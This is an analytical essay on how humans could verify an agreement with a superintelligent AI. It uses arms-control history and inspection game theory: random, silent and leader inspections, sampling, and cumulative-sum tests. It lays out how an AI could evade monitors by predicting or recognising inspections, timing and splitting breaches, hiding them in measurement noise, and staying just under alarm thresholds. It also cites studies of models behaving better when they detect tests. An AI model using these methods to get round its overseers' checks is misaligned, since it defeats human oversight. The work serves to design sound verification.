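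The agency's goal of one month does not meet Nitze's standard for a country that is fully prepared. But its conversion times assume a country that has secretly finished everything else. One that still had to build a facility or test its methods would take longer, and the risk of early detection may deter some countries from trying.

### Three breaches

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme. The treaty provided for no inspectors. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk exposed the programme in April 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A defector described the wider programme to British officials in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

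Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention went undetected for seven years, and attribution took another thirteen. One difficulty was that the convention allows defensive research, and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the line between permitted and forbidden biological work as murky. American officials had also damaged their own credibility. In the 1980s they accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" affair, but their evidence did not persuade many friendly governments. The United States, Britain and Russia began a joint process to secure full Russian compliance only twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

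In Iraq, the main failure was detection. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium at sites it had not declared. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War. A one-month timeliness goal does not help with material whose existence inspectors do not suspect. An inspection system that is unlikely to find a breach can even do harm, because people may relax. The Foreign Service Journal calls such inspection "feel-good verification".

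It was much easier to attribute the breach and respond to it once inspectors were inside Iraq. Roberts considers the existing network of arms control treaties essential to creating the political will to impose harsh terms on Iraq. But the war had begun because Iraq invaded Kuwait, and without the war the programme might have stayed hidden for years. The IAEA responded in 1993 by starting reforms to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. These led in 1997 to a model agreement under which countries can give inspectors more information and access.

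Russia's 9M729 cruise missile shows how slow a response can be even after detection. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), on-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated their banned missiles. Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in a statement quoted in Conservative Daily News' *DNI Coats* that Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and first tested it late in that decade.

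Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile by using an exception in the INF Treaty, which allowed ground tests of longer-range missiles from fixed launchers if the missiles were meant for ships or aircraft. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* explains that Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

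The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports the American findings that Russia finished its main test programme in 2015 and had fielded multiple battalions by the end of 2018. The United States reviewed its policy extensively in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019. About five years passed between the first tests and the public accusation, and another five before the treaty ended.

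Detection and attribution were slow, but the response was the clearest failure. American officials accused Russia before it had fielded the missile in numbers, but they did not stop the deployment. Leaving the treaty freed the United States to build similar missiles, but Russia kept the benefit of its breach. While the treaty was still in force, the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reported several analysts' warning that withdrawing from arms control agreements might harm American security by removing all limits on Russia's nuclear forces.

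### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" His earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), argues that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. According to Roberts, Iklé warned in the 1961 article that a violator will also prepare for being caught, by finding ways to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

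Iklé distinguished military measures that restore the situation that existed before the agreement from those that go further and leave the violator worse off. He thought restoration alone would be a weak deterrent, since a violator would gain if it escaped notice and end up roughly where it started if caught. Nitze's standard requires at least restoration, because a response that denies the violator the benefit has to restore the balance, which is possible only while the gain can still be reversed.

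The injured party may also hesitate to respond. Iklé expected governments to put other long-term policies ahead of punishing a past breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Ifft, who is much more favourable to arms control, says responses to violations are probably the weakest part of verification systems.

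These delays would probably be longer with a superintelligence. If hospitals and businesses depended on it, humans would have a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation for a suspected breach. The AI could slow attribution by giving several plausible explanations, each of which experts would have to investigate. It could also slow the decision about how to respond by offering concessions that only some governments wanted.

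### A breach that grows during the response

The balance between the United States and Russia changed slowly enough that a response after several years could still matter. An AI's advantage might grow much faster. Here, "advantage" means its lead over humans in whatever would decide a conflict, such as computing power or industrial capacity. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

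2^(*t*/*d*).

If the advantage doubles every three months and humans take nine months to respond, it will be eight times greater (2³) by the time they finish. The table gives the growth for other assumptions. Nobody has measured these rates for a superintelligence.

| Advantage doubles every | Growth after 3 months | Growth after 9 months | Growth after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
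| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times | about 262,000 times |

The same formula gives the breakout time. If humans can undo a breach until the AI's advantage has grown by a factor *F*, they have *d* × log₂*F* months, where *d* is the doubling time. With a *d* of three months and an *F* of 4, that is six months, so a nine-month response fails even if humans detect the breach immediately. Strengthening their position enough to double *F* adds only one doubling time, or three months. An *F* of 16 would give them a year, leaving three months for detection, attribution and the decision.

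The sunlight term shows how a sensible tolerance can use up this time. Suppose the AI suddenly blocked 0.3% of Earth's sunlight. This would not breach the daily limit of 0.5%, and the average over the previous year would take eight months to reach its limit of 0.2% below the baseline. By then, the AI's advantage would have grown about sixfold. By the end of the nine-month response, it would have grown about fiftyfold. The radiometers would show the drop much earlier, so the agreement could also limit the monthly average, but this would increase the risk of mistaking sunspots for a breach.

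A meter at a declared site can reveal a breach of the power cap within an hour, so nearly all the delay would come from attributing the breach, deciding how to respond and then responding. At an undeclared site, detection might take years, as it did in Iraq.

Humans would also struggle to estimate the breakout time. The IAEA can estimate conversion times partly because people have made bomb parts before, but there is no such record for a superintelligence. The agency deals with its uncertainty by assuming that a country has already made every other preparation. If humans assumed the same about an AI, the estimated breakout time might be a few hours or even zero.

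### When any breach is decisive

If the first breach gives a violator all the advantage it needs, it doesn't help that the advantage would otherwise grow slowly. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009), by a former American arms control official, discusses this problem in connection with a proposed treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons.

Ford argues that a little cheating matters less among countries with large arsenals. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, secretly gathering material for another 30 would not completely overturn the strategic balance. But once every country had given up its nuclear weapons, even one hidden weapon could matter, so cheating would become militarily significant "essentially immediately". Brown's double bind would no longer work, because a breach could be small enough to hide and still be decisive.

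Ford was writing about nuclear weapons, and his argument applies to some terms of the AI agreement more than others. Losing 0.1% of sunlight would do little direct harm, and drawing 101 megawatts instead of 100 would probably not be decisive. But if one copy of the AI running outside human control could win a conflict, a breach of the ban on preparing to overturn the agreement would be decisive as soon as that copy existed, and no later check could meet Nitze's standard.

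This argument has limits. One bomb would not necessarily give its owner control of the world, since other countries would still have conventional forces and might be able to rebuild their own bombs. An escaped copy would likewise need computers and electricity, and probably factories, before it could win. Limits on those resources could keep a small breach from becoming decisive for a while, much as the ban on flight tests would have made hidden missiles less reliable. The IAEA sets a longer deadline of one year for low-enriched uranium for a similar reason, because that material is several slow steps away from a bomb.

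Humans could also shorten the delays on their side. If the agreement guaranteed sunlight whatever the cause of a shortfall, for example, they would not have to establish the cause before responding. They could also agree in advance that a particular reading triggers a particular response, which would cut the decision time to almost zero. But an automatic response leaves less time to correct mistakes. The mistaken nuclear test charge of 1987 took three years to clear up, and the continuous power monitor described earlier would produce about three false alarms a day. Automatic responses would have to be mild enough for humans to tolerate accidental ones, and a mild response may not stop a superintelligence.

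Later checks can therefore meet Nitze's standard only when a breach becomes visible early, grows slowly and stays reversible. To stop faster breaches, humans would need a mechanism that acts without waiting for anyone to investigate or decide. For example, a circuit breaker on a data centre's supply cable could cut the power within a second of the load passing 105 megawatts. Humans would still have to verify beforehand that the AI could not disable the breaker or get electricity another way. If they overlooked a second source of power, the breaker would not trip and the meter would read normally throughout the breach.

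## Random inspection of a party that plans around it

Humans trying to rule out a second source of power could not search every building, cable and server at once. Verifiers with limited resources usually inspect a sample, chosen at random so that the other side cannot prepare for it. Game theorists have studied such inspections since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on them. These theorists assume that the other side plans around the inspections, so their models suit this problem.

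The verifier can also use random inspection to learn about the places and times that nobody checks. If the expected loss from a breach exceeds the expected gain everywhere, an AI that weighs its odds will comply everywhere, whether or not it is sincere. The verifier then doesn't need to distinguish sincere parties from strategic ones, which it couldn't do from a clean record.

### When a breach is a losing bet

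Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a game between an inspector and an inspectee, here the verifier and the AI, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Verifier's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI complies | 0 | 0 |
| The AI breaches and the verifier detects it | −*a* | −*b* |
| The AI breaches and the verifier misses it | −*c* | *d* |

All four letters stand for positive numbers. The prize *d* is what the AI gains from an undetected breach, and the penalty *b* is what it loses from a detected one. The verifier prefers no breach, since it loses *a* from a breach it detects and a larger amount, *c*, from one it misses.

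If the verifier misses a breach with probability β, the AI's average payoff from breaching is *d*β − *b*(1 − β). Complying pays zero, so it is the AI's best reply only if that average is negative. This requires a detection probability of

1 − β > *d*/(*b* + *d*).

If the prize equals the penalty, the verifier has to detect more than half of all breaches. If the prize is 99 times the penalty (*d* = 99*b*), it has to detect more than 99%. If it caught only 95%, the AI would gain an average of 4*b* per breach (0.05 × 99*b* − 0.95 × *b*). A prize a million times the penalty raises the threshold to 99.9999%, and with no penalty the threshold is 100%.

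The detection probability is the chance that inspectors visit a site multiplied by the chance that they find a breach when they visit. If they visit half the time and find 90% of breaches when they do, the detection probability is 45%, which is too low even when *d* = *b*.

Arms control officials have often criticised game theorists for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that complying with a treaty is a state's best choice without working out what the state could expect from breaking it.

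### False alarms and skipped inspections

So far, the verifier has had no reason not to inspect. Avenhaus then adds false alarms, which occur with probability α when the verifier inspects a party that is complying. Each one costs the verifier *e* and the AI *f*. Because the AI now risks a cost even when it complies, the threshold rises slightly:

1 − β > (*d* + α*f*)/(*b* + *d*).

False alarms also give the verifier a reason not to inspect. If it felt sure that the AI was complying, it would skip the inspection, since any alarm would be false. An AI that expected this would breach. A verifier that expected the breach would inspect, and the AI would then do better to comply. When both sides choose at the same time, any pair of fixed choices gives one side a reason to switch, so both randomise.

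In the resulting Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own plan, the AI breaches some of the time. Suppose that *d* = *b*, that the AI loses a tenth of *b* from a false alarm, and that inspections detect 90% of breaches with a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that detecting a breach spares the verifier ten times the loss that a false alarm causes it. The verifier then inspects about 56% of the time, and the AI breaches with a probability of 1 in 181, or about 0.6%. That is a high risk for an agreement that might decide humanity's future.

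### Announcing the odds in advance

Avenhaus removes this remaining risk by having the verifier announce its inspection plan and commit to it before the AI decides what to do. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. In Avenhaus's version, the verifier always inspects and announces how sensitive its alarm will be. The AI does best to comply if the sensitivity is above a critical level and to breach if it is below. At the critical level the AI does equally well either way, so the verifier can set the sensitivity there, or slightly higher to break the tie, and the AI complies.

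The price is a higher rate of false alarms. Suppose a breach would raise a noisy reading by three standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of the noise. If *d* = *b*, the verifier can set the alarm about three standard deviations above normal, and only 0.13% of honest readings will trigger it. If *d* = 99*b*, the alarm has to go off at 0.67 standard deviations, and 25% of honest readings will trigger it. (Both figures leave out the small correction for *f*.)

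Leadership works because the verifier commits to inspecting even when it expects to find nothing. For humans, this might mean paying for inspections every month for decades without ever finding a breach. They would publish the odds of an inspection but keep the result of each draw secret. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the principle to inspections over time, again assuming that the inspector tells the other side its procedures beforehand.

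### Three inspections in twelve months

A verifier with a limited budget must also decide when to use its inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses a game in which the verifier has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods. The AI sees each inspection when it happens and can count how many remain. The verifier detects a breach only if it inspects in the same period, and a detected breach ends the game. The game is recursive because each period leaves the same game with one fewer period and, if the verifier inspected, one fewer inspection.

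The solution depends on the *penalty factor* *g*, the AI's loss from a detected breach as a multiple of the prize. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*, and let

*s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0)*g*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*g*^(*m*−1) + … + C(*n*, *m*).

The verifier should inspect in the first period with probability *s*(*n*−1, *m*−1)/*s*(*n*, *m*). If the AI intends a single breach with a prize of 1, the value of the game to the verifier is −C(*n*−1, *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*).

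With three inspections over twelve months and a penalty factor of 1, *s*(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and *s*(11, 2) = 1 + 11 + 55 = 67. The verifier inspects in the first month with probability 67/299, or about 22%. If it does, it has two inspections left for eleven months, and the chance of an inspection in the second month is 11/67, or about 16%. If it doesn't, that chance is 56/232, or about 24%.

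The value of the game is −165/299, so the AI can expect to gain about 55% of the prize. An immediate breach yields this gain because it succeeds with probability 232/299 and fails with probability 67/299, a difference of 165/299. More inspections reduce this gain.

| Inspections in 12 months | Chance of inspection in the first month | AI's expected gain, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 85% |
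| 3 | 22.4% | 55% |
| 6 | 40.8% | 18% |
| 9 | 49.3% | 1.4% |
| 11 | 49.99% | 0.02% |

The chance of inspection approaches 50%, the threshold for deterring a breach when the prize equals the penalty, but reaches it only when the verifier has enough inspections for every month. With fewer, the inspections may run out early. If the verifier commits to these odds in advance, the AI complies while any inspections remain and breaches once they run out. With three inspections, there is a 55% chance that the last one takes place before the final month.

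As a remedy, von Stengel suggests writing an average frequency of inspection into the treaty instead of a fixed number, along with a public device for making the random draws. The AI could then never be sure it had seen the last inspection. With a penalty factor of 1, the chance of inspection would have to exceed 50% every month, or an average of more than six inspections a year. If *d* = 99*b*, it would have to exceed 99%, and random inspection would save almost no inspections compared with inspecting every month.

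The verifier would not know how many breaches the AI has already got away with, but the verifier's best plan in von Stengel's game does not depend on that number. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each breach is proportional to its prize. That condition seems unlikely to hold for a superintelligence, since the last step towards overturning the agreement would bring the largest prize and perhaps no penalty.

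### Deadlines and silent inspections

Many breaches leave lasting traces, such as a hidden data centre, so a later inspection can still find them, but it may come too late. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish two ways to model this. In "playing for time" games, the AI tries to delay detection as long as possible. In "critical time" games, the verifier wins only if it detects the breach before a deadline. They trace the deadline to the IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material.

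If the deadline is three months and a breach leaves lasting traces, four perfect inspections a year at regular intervals will catch every breach in time, and the verifier has no need for randomness. If it can afford only two, it can draw two of the four dates at random. As long as the AI cannot see which dates have passed without an inspection, it faces a 50% chance of detection in time. More generally, if *k* is no larger than the number of deadline periods in a year,

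chance of detection in time = *k* inspections × deadline in months ÷ 12.

With a one-month deadline, two inspections a year give only a 17% chance of catching a breach in time. If each inspection misses 10% of breaches, the verifier needs two in every three-month period to reach 99%, assuming their errors are independent. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) examines when inspections with false alarms and missed breaches can still deter a violator who faces such a deadline.

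An AI that knows when an inspection has taken place has an advantage. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, call an inspection *silent* if the other side learns of it only when it raises an alarm. In their example, a factory that may pollute a river is inspected once during the year and again, thoroughly, at the end.

In Avenhaus's results for a visible inspection, the best date for a perfect inspection is the middle of the year. The violator gets six months whether it starts on the first day and continues until the inspection, or waits until the inspectors leave and continues until the end of the year. If the inspection is silent, the violator cannot wait for the inspectors to leave. The verifier picks a random date in roughly the first 63% of the year, and the violator can expect only 37% of the year, or about four and a half months. The penalty needed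 to deter a breach also falls, from 50% to 37% of what the violator would gain from a full undetected year.

In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the violator's share rises to 41% when an inspection has a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a breach. A false alarm helps the violator because the violator then knows that the year's only inspection is over.

### How many items to inspect

At a declared data centre, inspectors might check whether each server is doing only its declared work. If *m* of the *N* servers are doing something forbidden, and inspectors accept a probability β of missing all of them, the sample needs about

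*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*m*)) servers.

The IAEA uses this approach for nuclear material. The agency plans for the case where enough items have been falsified to yield a significant quantity, and approximates the chance of picking at least one of them, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and the verifier wants a 99% chance of detection. If the forbidden work needs 100 servers, inspectors have to check about 450. If it needs ten, they have to check about 3,700, and if it needs only one, 9,900. The efficiency gains described earlier would reduce the number of servers needed from 100 to about 21 within a year, raising the sample from about 450 to about 2,000. These figures assume that inspectors recognise forbidden work whenever they check a server that is doing it.

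A strategic party will cheat using as few items as it can. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a plant operator who takes all the nuclear material from each of as few containers as possible. Humans would similarly have to base the sample size on the smallest number of servers that could do harm, and a superintelligence would probably know that number better than they did.

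### Draws that the AI cannot predict

All these models assume that the other side cannot predict the draw. An IAEA statistical manual covers drawing random samples with a printed table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. These methods may be good enough against a government. But calculators and computers often produce random numbers from a formula and a starting value, and anyone who knows both can reproduce the whole sequence. Human inspectors who tried to choose at random in their heads would probably be predictable too.

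Even occasional leaks of the inspection schedule matter. If humans inspect a site in half of all months and the AI learns the result of one draw in ten in advance, it will know that no inspection is coming in about 5% of months. Over a year, it has a 46% chance of at least one such month.

Physical randomness can restore this assumption almost completely. Officials from several countries could each roll dice, keep the results covered until everyone had rolled, and then add them to select a site. The AI could not predict the total as long as one country's dice were fair and nobody leaked that roll. However, the result then has to reach the inspectors, whose flight bookings and messages could reveal the site. The inspection also has to happen before the AI would have time to hide the evidence.

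### Recognising an inspection

In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors cost about twice as much as they collected in fines. In Avenhaus's model, fines should just cover the cost. He suggests that the shortfall arises partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognise inspectors before they can check tickets.

AI developers have a similar problem, because current models often recognise safety tests. One measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried 12 models on a newer collection in *EvalDetectBench* and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of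 the three commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these scores measure how well models can recognise tests when prompted, not how often they consider the possibility on their own.

There is some evidence that AI models can tell when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and in under 1% of real conversations. The ability also seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

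The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a small, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely changed its predecessor's rate. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that three open-weight models were less often unsafe in episodes where their reasoning mentioned a possible test. One of them was unsafe in 24% of those episodes and 39% of the others.

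However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. How much test awareness changes behaviour is often unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier model, but gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

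These findings concern models far weaker than a superintelligence, and many of the tests were artificial scenarios, which are probably easier to recognise than a hidden meter. But an AI that intended to breach would have a strong reason to use any ability to recognise inspections. Suppose humans inspect half the time, and the AI correctly recognises 90% of inspections and 90% of periods without one. If it breaches only when it thinks there is no inspection, the chance that a breach coincides with an inspection falls from 50% to 10%. To bring that chance back to 50%, humans would have to inspect 90% of the time.

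Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot distinguish a model that behaves the same everywhere from one that behaves well only in tests. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, it schemes 25% of the time in real use.

Humans could avoid the problem by choosing what to inspect after the fact. Sealed instruments would record every hour of the month, and officials would randomly choose which hours to examine once the month was over. While it was acting, the AI could not tell which hours would be examined, because no one would have chosen them yet. This works only if the AI cannot alter the records, and it can delay detection by up to a month.

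### A penalty that may not exist

The threshold also depends on the AI facing a real penalty, which it might for the power cap. An AI that exceeded the cap by a few megawatts would gain little, and if it would lose more than that by being caught, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

If a breach would let the AI overturn the agreement, humans could impose a penalty only if they detected the breach in time to stop it. Even then, the AI's gain from succeeding may be so large that deterring it would take a detection probability close to 100%, and randomizing inspections better would not help. Humans would also have to guess how much the AI valued the gain and feared the penalty. If they thought the gain, *d*, was 9 times the penalty, *b*, and aimed for a detection probability of 95%, but *d* was really 99*b*, a breach would be worth 4*b* on average to the AI.

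### When the AI sets the missed-breach rate

The last assumption is that the verifier knows β, the chance of missing something. In ordinary statistics, β depends on the instrument and on nature. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test in which the other side can manipulate the data to conceal what it has done.

With the noisy reading above, an alarm set at 0.67 standard deviations catches 99% of breaches that raise the reading by three standard deviations, but only 63% of those that raise it by one. The AI chooses how large a breach to attempt, and it could also spread a breach thinly over time. Inspectors of nuclear material face the same problem. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* describes a diverter who falsifies many measurements slightly and hides this by inflating its random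 error. To calculate their chance of detection, inspectors need a figure for that inflation, which the diverter controls.

Humans can partly restore the assumption by calculating β for the smallest breach that would do serious harm, assuming the AI hides it in the way that is hardest to detect. They can do this fairly well for the power cap at a declared site, where any extra computing has to draw electricity. But they can include only the hiding methods they know about. If the AI found another, humans might announce a detection probability of 99% in good faith when the true figure was close to zero.

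## Small and deniable breaches that add up

A party that wants to avoid triggering an alarm can split one large breach into many small ones. Even a verifier that notices each of them may decide that none is worth disputing.

### Why nobody stops the first slice

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling explains the method with a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are asking him not to swim too far. Political scientists call this *salami tactics*. The name dates from at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting off his rivals "like slices of salami".

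*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*. A fait accompli changes the situation without the other side's consent, so the injured party must either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016. His research found that states gain territory this way roughly nine times as often as by threats. But Dartmouth's Dickey Center, describing Altman's later book on 175 attempted conquests, says that miscalculated seizures sparked many of the wars since 1945.

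Giving up slices can be rational. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide territory repeatedly, where holding more of it improves a state's chance of winning a war. In each round the first state claims a share, and the second accepts or fights. The first state does best to take the largest slice that the second would rather lose than fight over. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, Fearon's equation gives

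slice per round = *c*(1 − δ)².

Here *c* is the second state's cost of war, measured in rounds of holding all the territory, and δ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If *c* is 2 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 2% of the territory. A state that started with half would have 40% after five rounds, without a war. Each concession makes sense at the time but weakens the state for the next round.

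How far the process goes depends on how much power each small gain brings. Fearon finds that if small gains greatly improve a state's odds in war, the weaker state loses everything or nearly everything. If small gains matter less, the two sides usually settle into a stable division. The first case probably applies to an AI that could use extra computing power to obtain still more.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why the size of each step matters. A state that is losing power fights when power would shift in one round by more than the two sides save by avoiding war. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake and both sides care a great deal about the future. The threshold is then a shift of 25 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning, so a single jump of 30 points would lead to war, but six jumps of 5 points would not.

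In both models, the weaker side sees every step and knows what its rival wants. Humans would be less sure of either. Britain had a similar problem in the 1930s, as Powell described in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996). A declining state should make concessions to a rival with limited aims but fight early against one with unlimited aims, and the first few slices may look the same in both cases.

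### Breaches with an innocent explanation

Schelling also describes how a state can test a commitment by trespassing and pretending it was an accident. If it meets resistance, it can withdraw without seeming to back down. If nobody objects, it can continue, and it has a precedent.

Writers on security call the space for such moves the *gray zone*. *Salami Tactics* quotes a description of it as "the ambiguous no-man's-land between peace and war", but considers the concept too broad to give precise guidance. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) studies a narrower category, geographical gray areas, which are unclear borders and islands located awkwardly between two countries. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted such areas, which made it easier to gain territory without provoking a war. In an agreement with an AI, the equivalent would be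 any limit that the text leaves vague.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was a large breach with a deniable purpose. Radars that warn of missile attack face outward from the border, while a radar that faces inward over a country's own territory can help direct interceptors against incoming missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty therefore used a radar's position and direction as a stand-in for its purpose. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. According to the Heritage Foundation, it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it.

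The United States found the radar in 1983. Until 1989, the Soviet government maintained that it was for tracking objects in space. That year the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation.

Hafemeister seems right that one radar had little military importance. But large radars take years to build, so the first of several would have been an important warning. Because the rule was about position, the United States could call the radar a violation without first proving its purpose.

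Under its comprehensive safeguards agreements with countries, the IAEA counts the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown" as a diversion, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb programme. An agreement with an AI could likewise treat any unexplained computing as a breach.

Such strict rules also catch honest mistakes. Hafemeister lists six minor Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. The Soviets moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty did not allow it, left two missiles at a base that should have had none, and refused for ten days to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes most of this to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

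Secretary of State James Baker extended Nitze's standard to cover patterns of small breaches, even if they "do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". Ford calls the combined Nitze-Baker standard the closest thing to an official test of effective verification. Verifiers applying it have to record breaches too small to matter individually and judge them together, but the standard doesn't include a way to interpret the patterns they find. The 200 missile movements were a pattern, but the Soviets had reported them to the United States, and the movements stopped after the two sides discussed them.

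### How spreading a breach hides it

Nuclear inspectors look for small losses of material by balancing a plant's books. They add what arrived to the opening stock, then subtract what left and the closing stock. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*. It is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted anything, because measurements have errors and material collects in pipes and waste.

Suppose someone removes a total of *D* kilograms over *n* periods, and each period's balance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. Adding up the balances gives an average of *D*, but the errors add up too. Their variances sum to *n*σ², so the total has a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The signal, measured in standard deviations, is

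*D*/(σ√*n*).

Suppose *D* is 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, and σ is 2 kilograms. If the thief takes everything in one month, that month's signal is 4 standard deviations, which is hard to miss. If the thief spreads it over twelve months, the signal is only about 1.15 standard deviations in the year's total and 0.33 in each month's balance. The IAEA calls gradual removal *protracted diversion* and removal all at once *abrupt diversion*.

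The table compares two alarms, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year.

| Alarm triggered by | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg goes in one month | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg goes over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Any single month's balance | 92% | 12% |
| The year's total | 31% | 31% |

The independence assumption can fail in two ways. Stocktaking errors largely cancel, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If they were the only errors, the year's total would be as accurate as a single month's, and the signal would stay at 4. But if a scale reads half a kilogram wrong in the same direction every month, the error grows to 6 kilograms over the year, which could hide most of the theft.

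This problem can be serious at large plants. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, was about 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. Officials later estimated that 118 kilograms had gone into waste and 29 had decayed into another element, which left 59 kilograms unexplained, more than seven significant quantities. The accounts alone could not rule out theft, though the shortfall did not prove it.

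### Tests that remember

A verifier can do better with a *cumulative-sum test*, which carries small discrepancies forward. The sum starts at zero, and each month the verifier adds the unexplained loss and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the verifier resets it to zero so that a long run of apparent gains cannot offset a later theft. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a set level.

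For the plant above, the verifier could use an allowance of a third of a kilogram per month and an alarm level of about 15 kilograms. By a standard approximation, this gives one false alarm every 20 years on average. It would catch a steady loss of two-thirds of a kilogram per month after about 34 months, when about 23 kilograms were missing. An alarm based on single months, with the same false alarm rate, would take nearly eight years to catch the same loss, when about 63 kilograms were missing.

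This is an improvement, but 23 kilograms is still almost three significant quantities. The test would also usually miss a sudden theft of 8 kilograms, because the sum would not reach 15, so the verifier needs the monthly alarm as well.

Counting the total can work better than measuring each addition. If inspectors count the chips in a data centre at the end of the year, their counting error is the same whether the AI added the extra chips in one delivery or in fifty. This does not help if the AI keeps the extra chips somewhere else.

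### An AI that knows the thresholds

A thief at a nuclear plant might guess how accurate the plant's instruments are, but a superintelligence could probably calculate their accuracy and work out which readings humans usually dismiss.

If the AI can calculate the cumulative sum itself, it could take material when the sum is low and stop when the sum nears the alarm threshold. The test still limits the damage, because taking more than the allowance on average will eventually set off the alarm. In this example, the AI could take at most about 4 kilograms a year over the long run.

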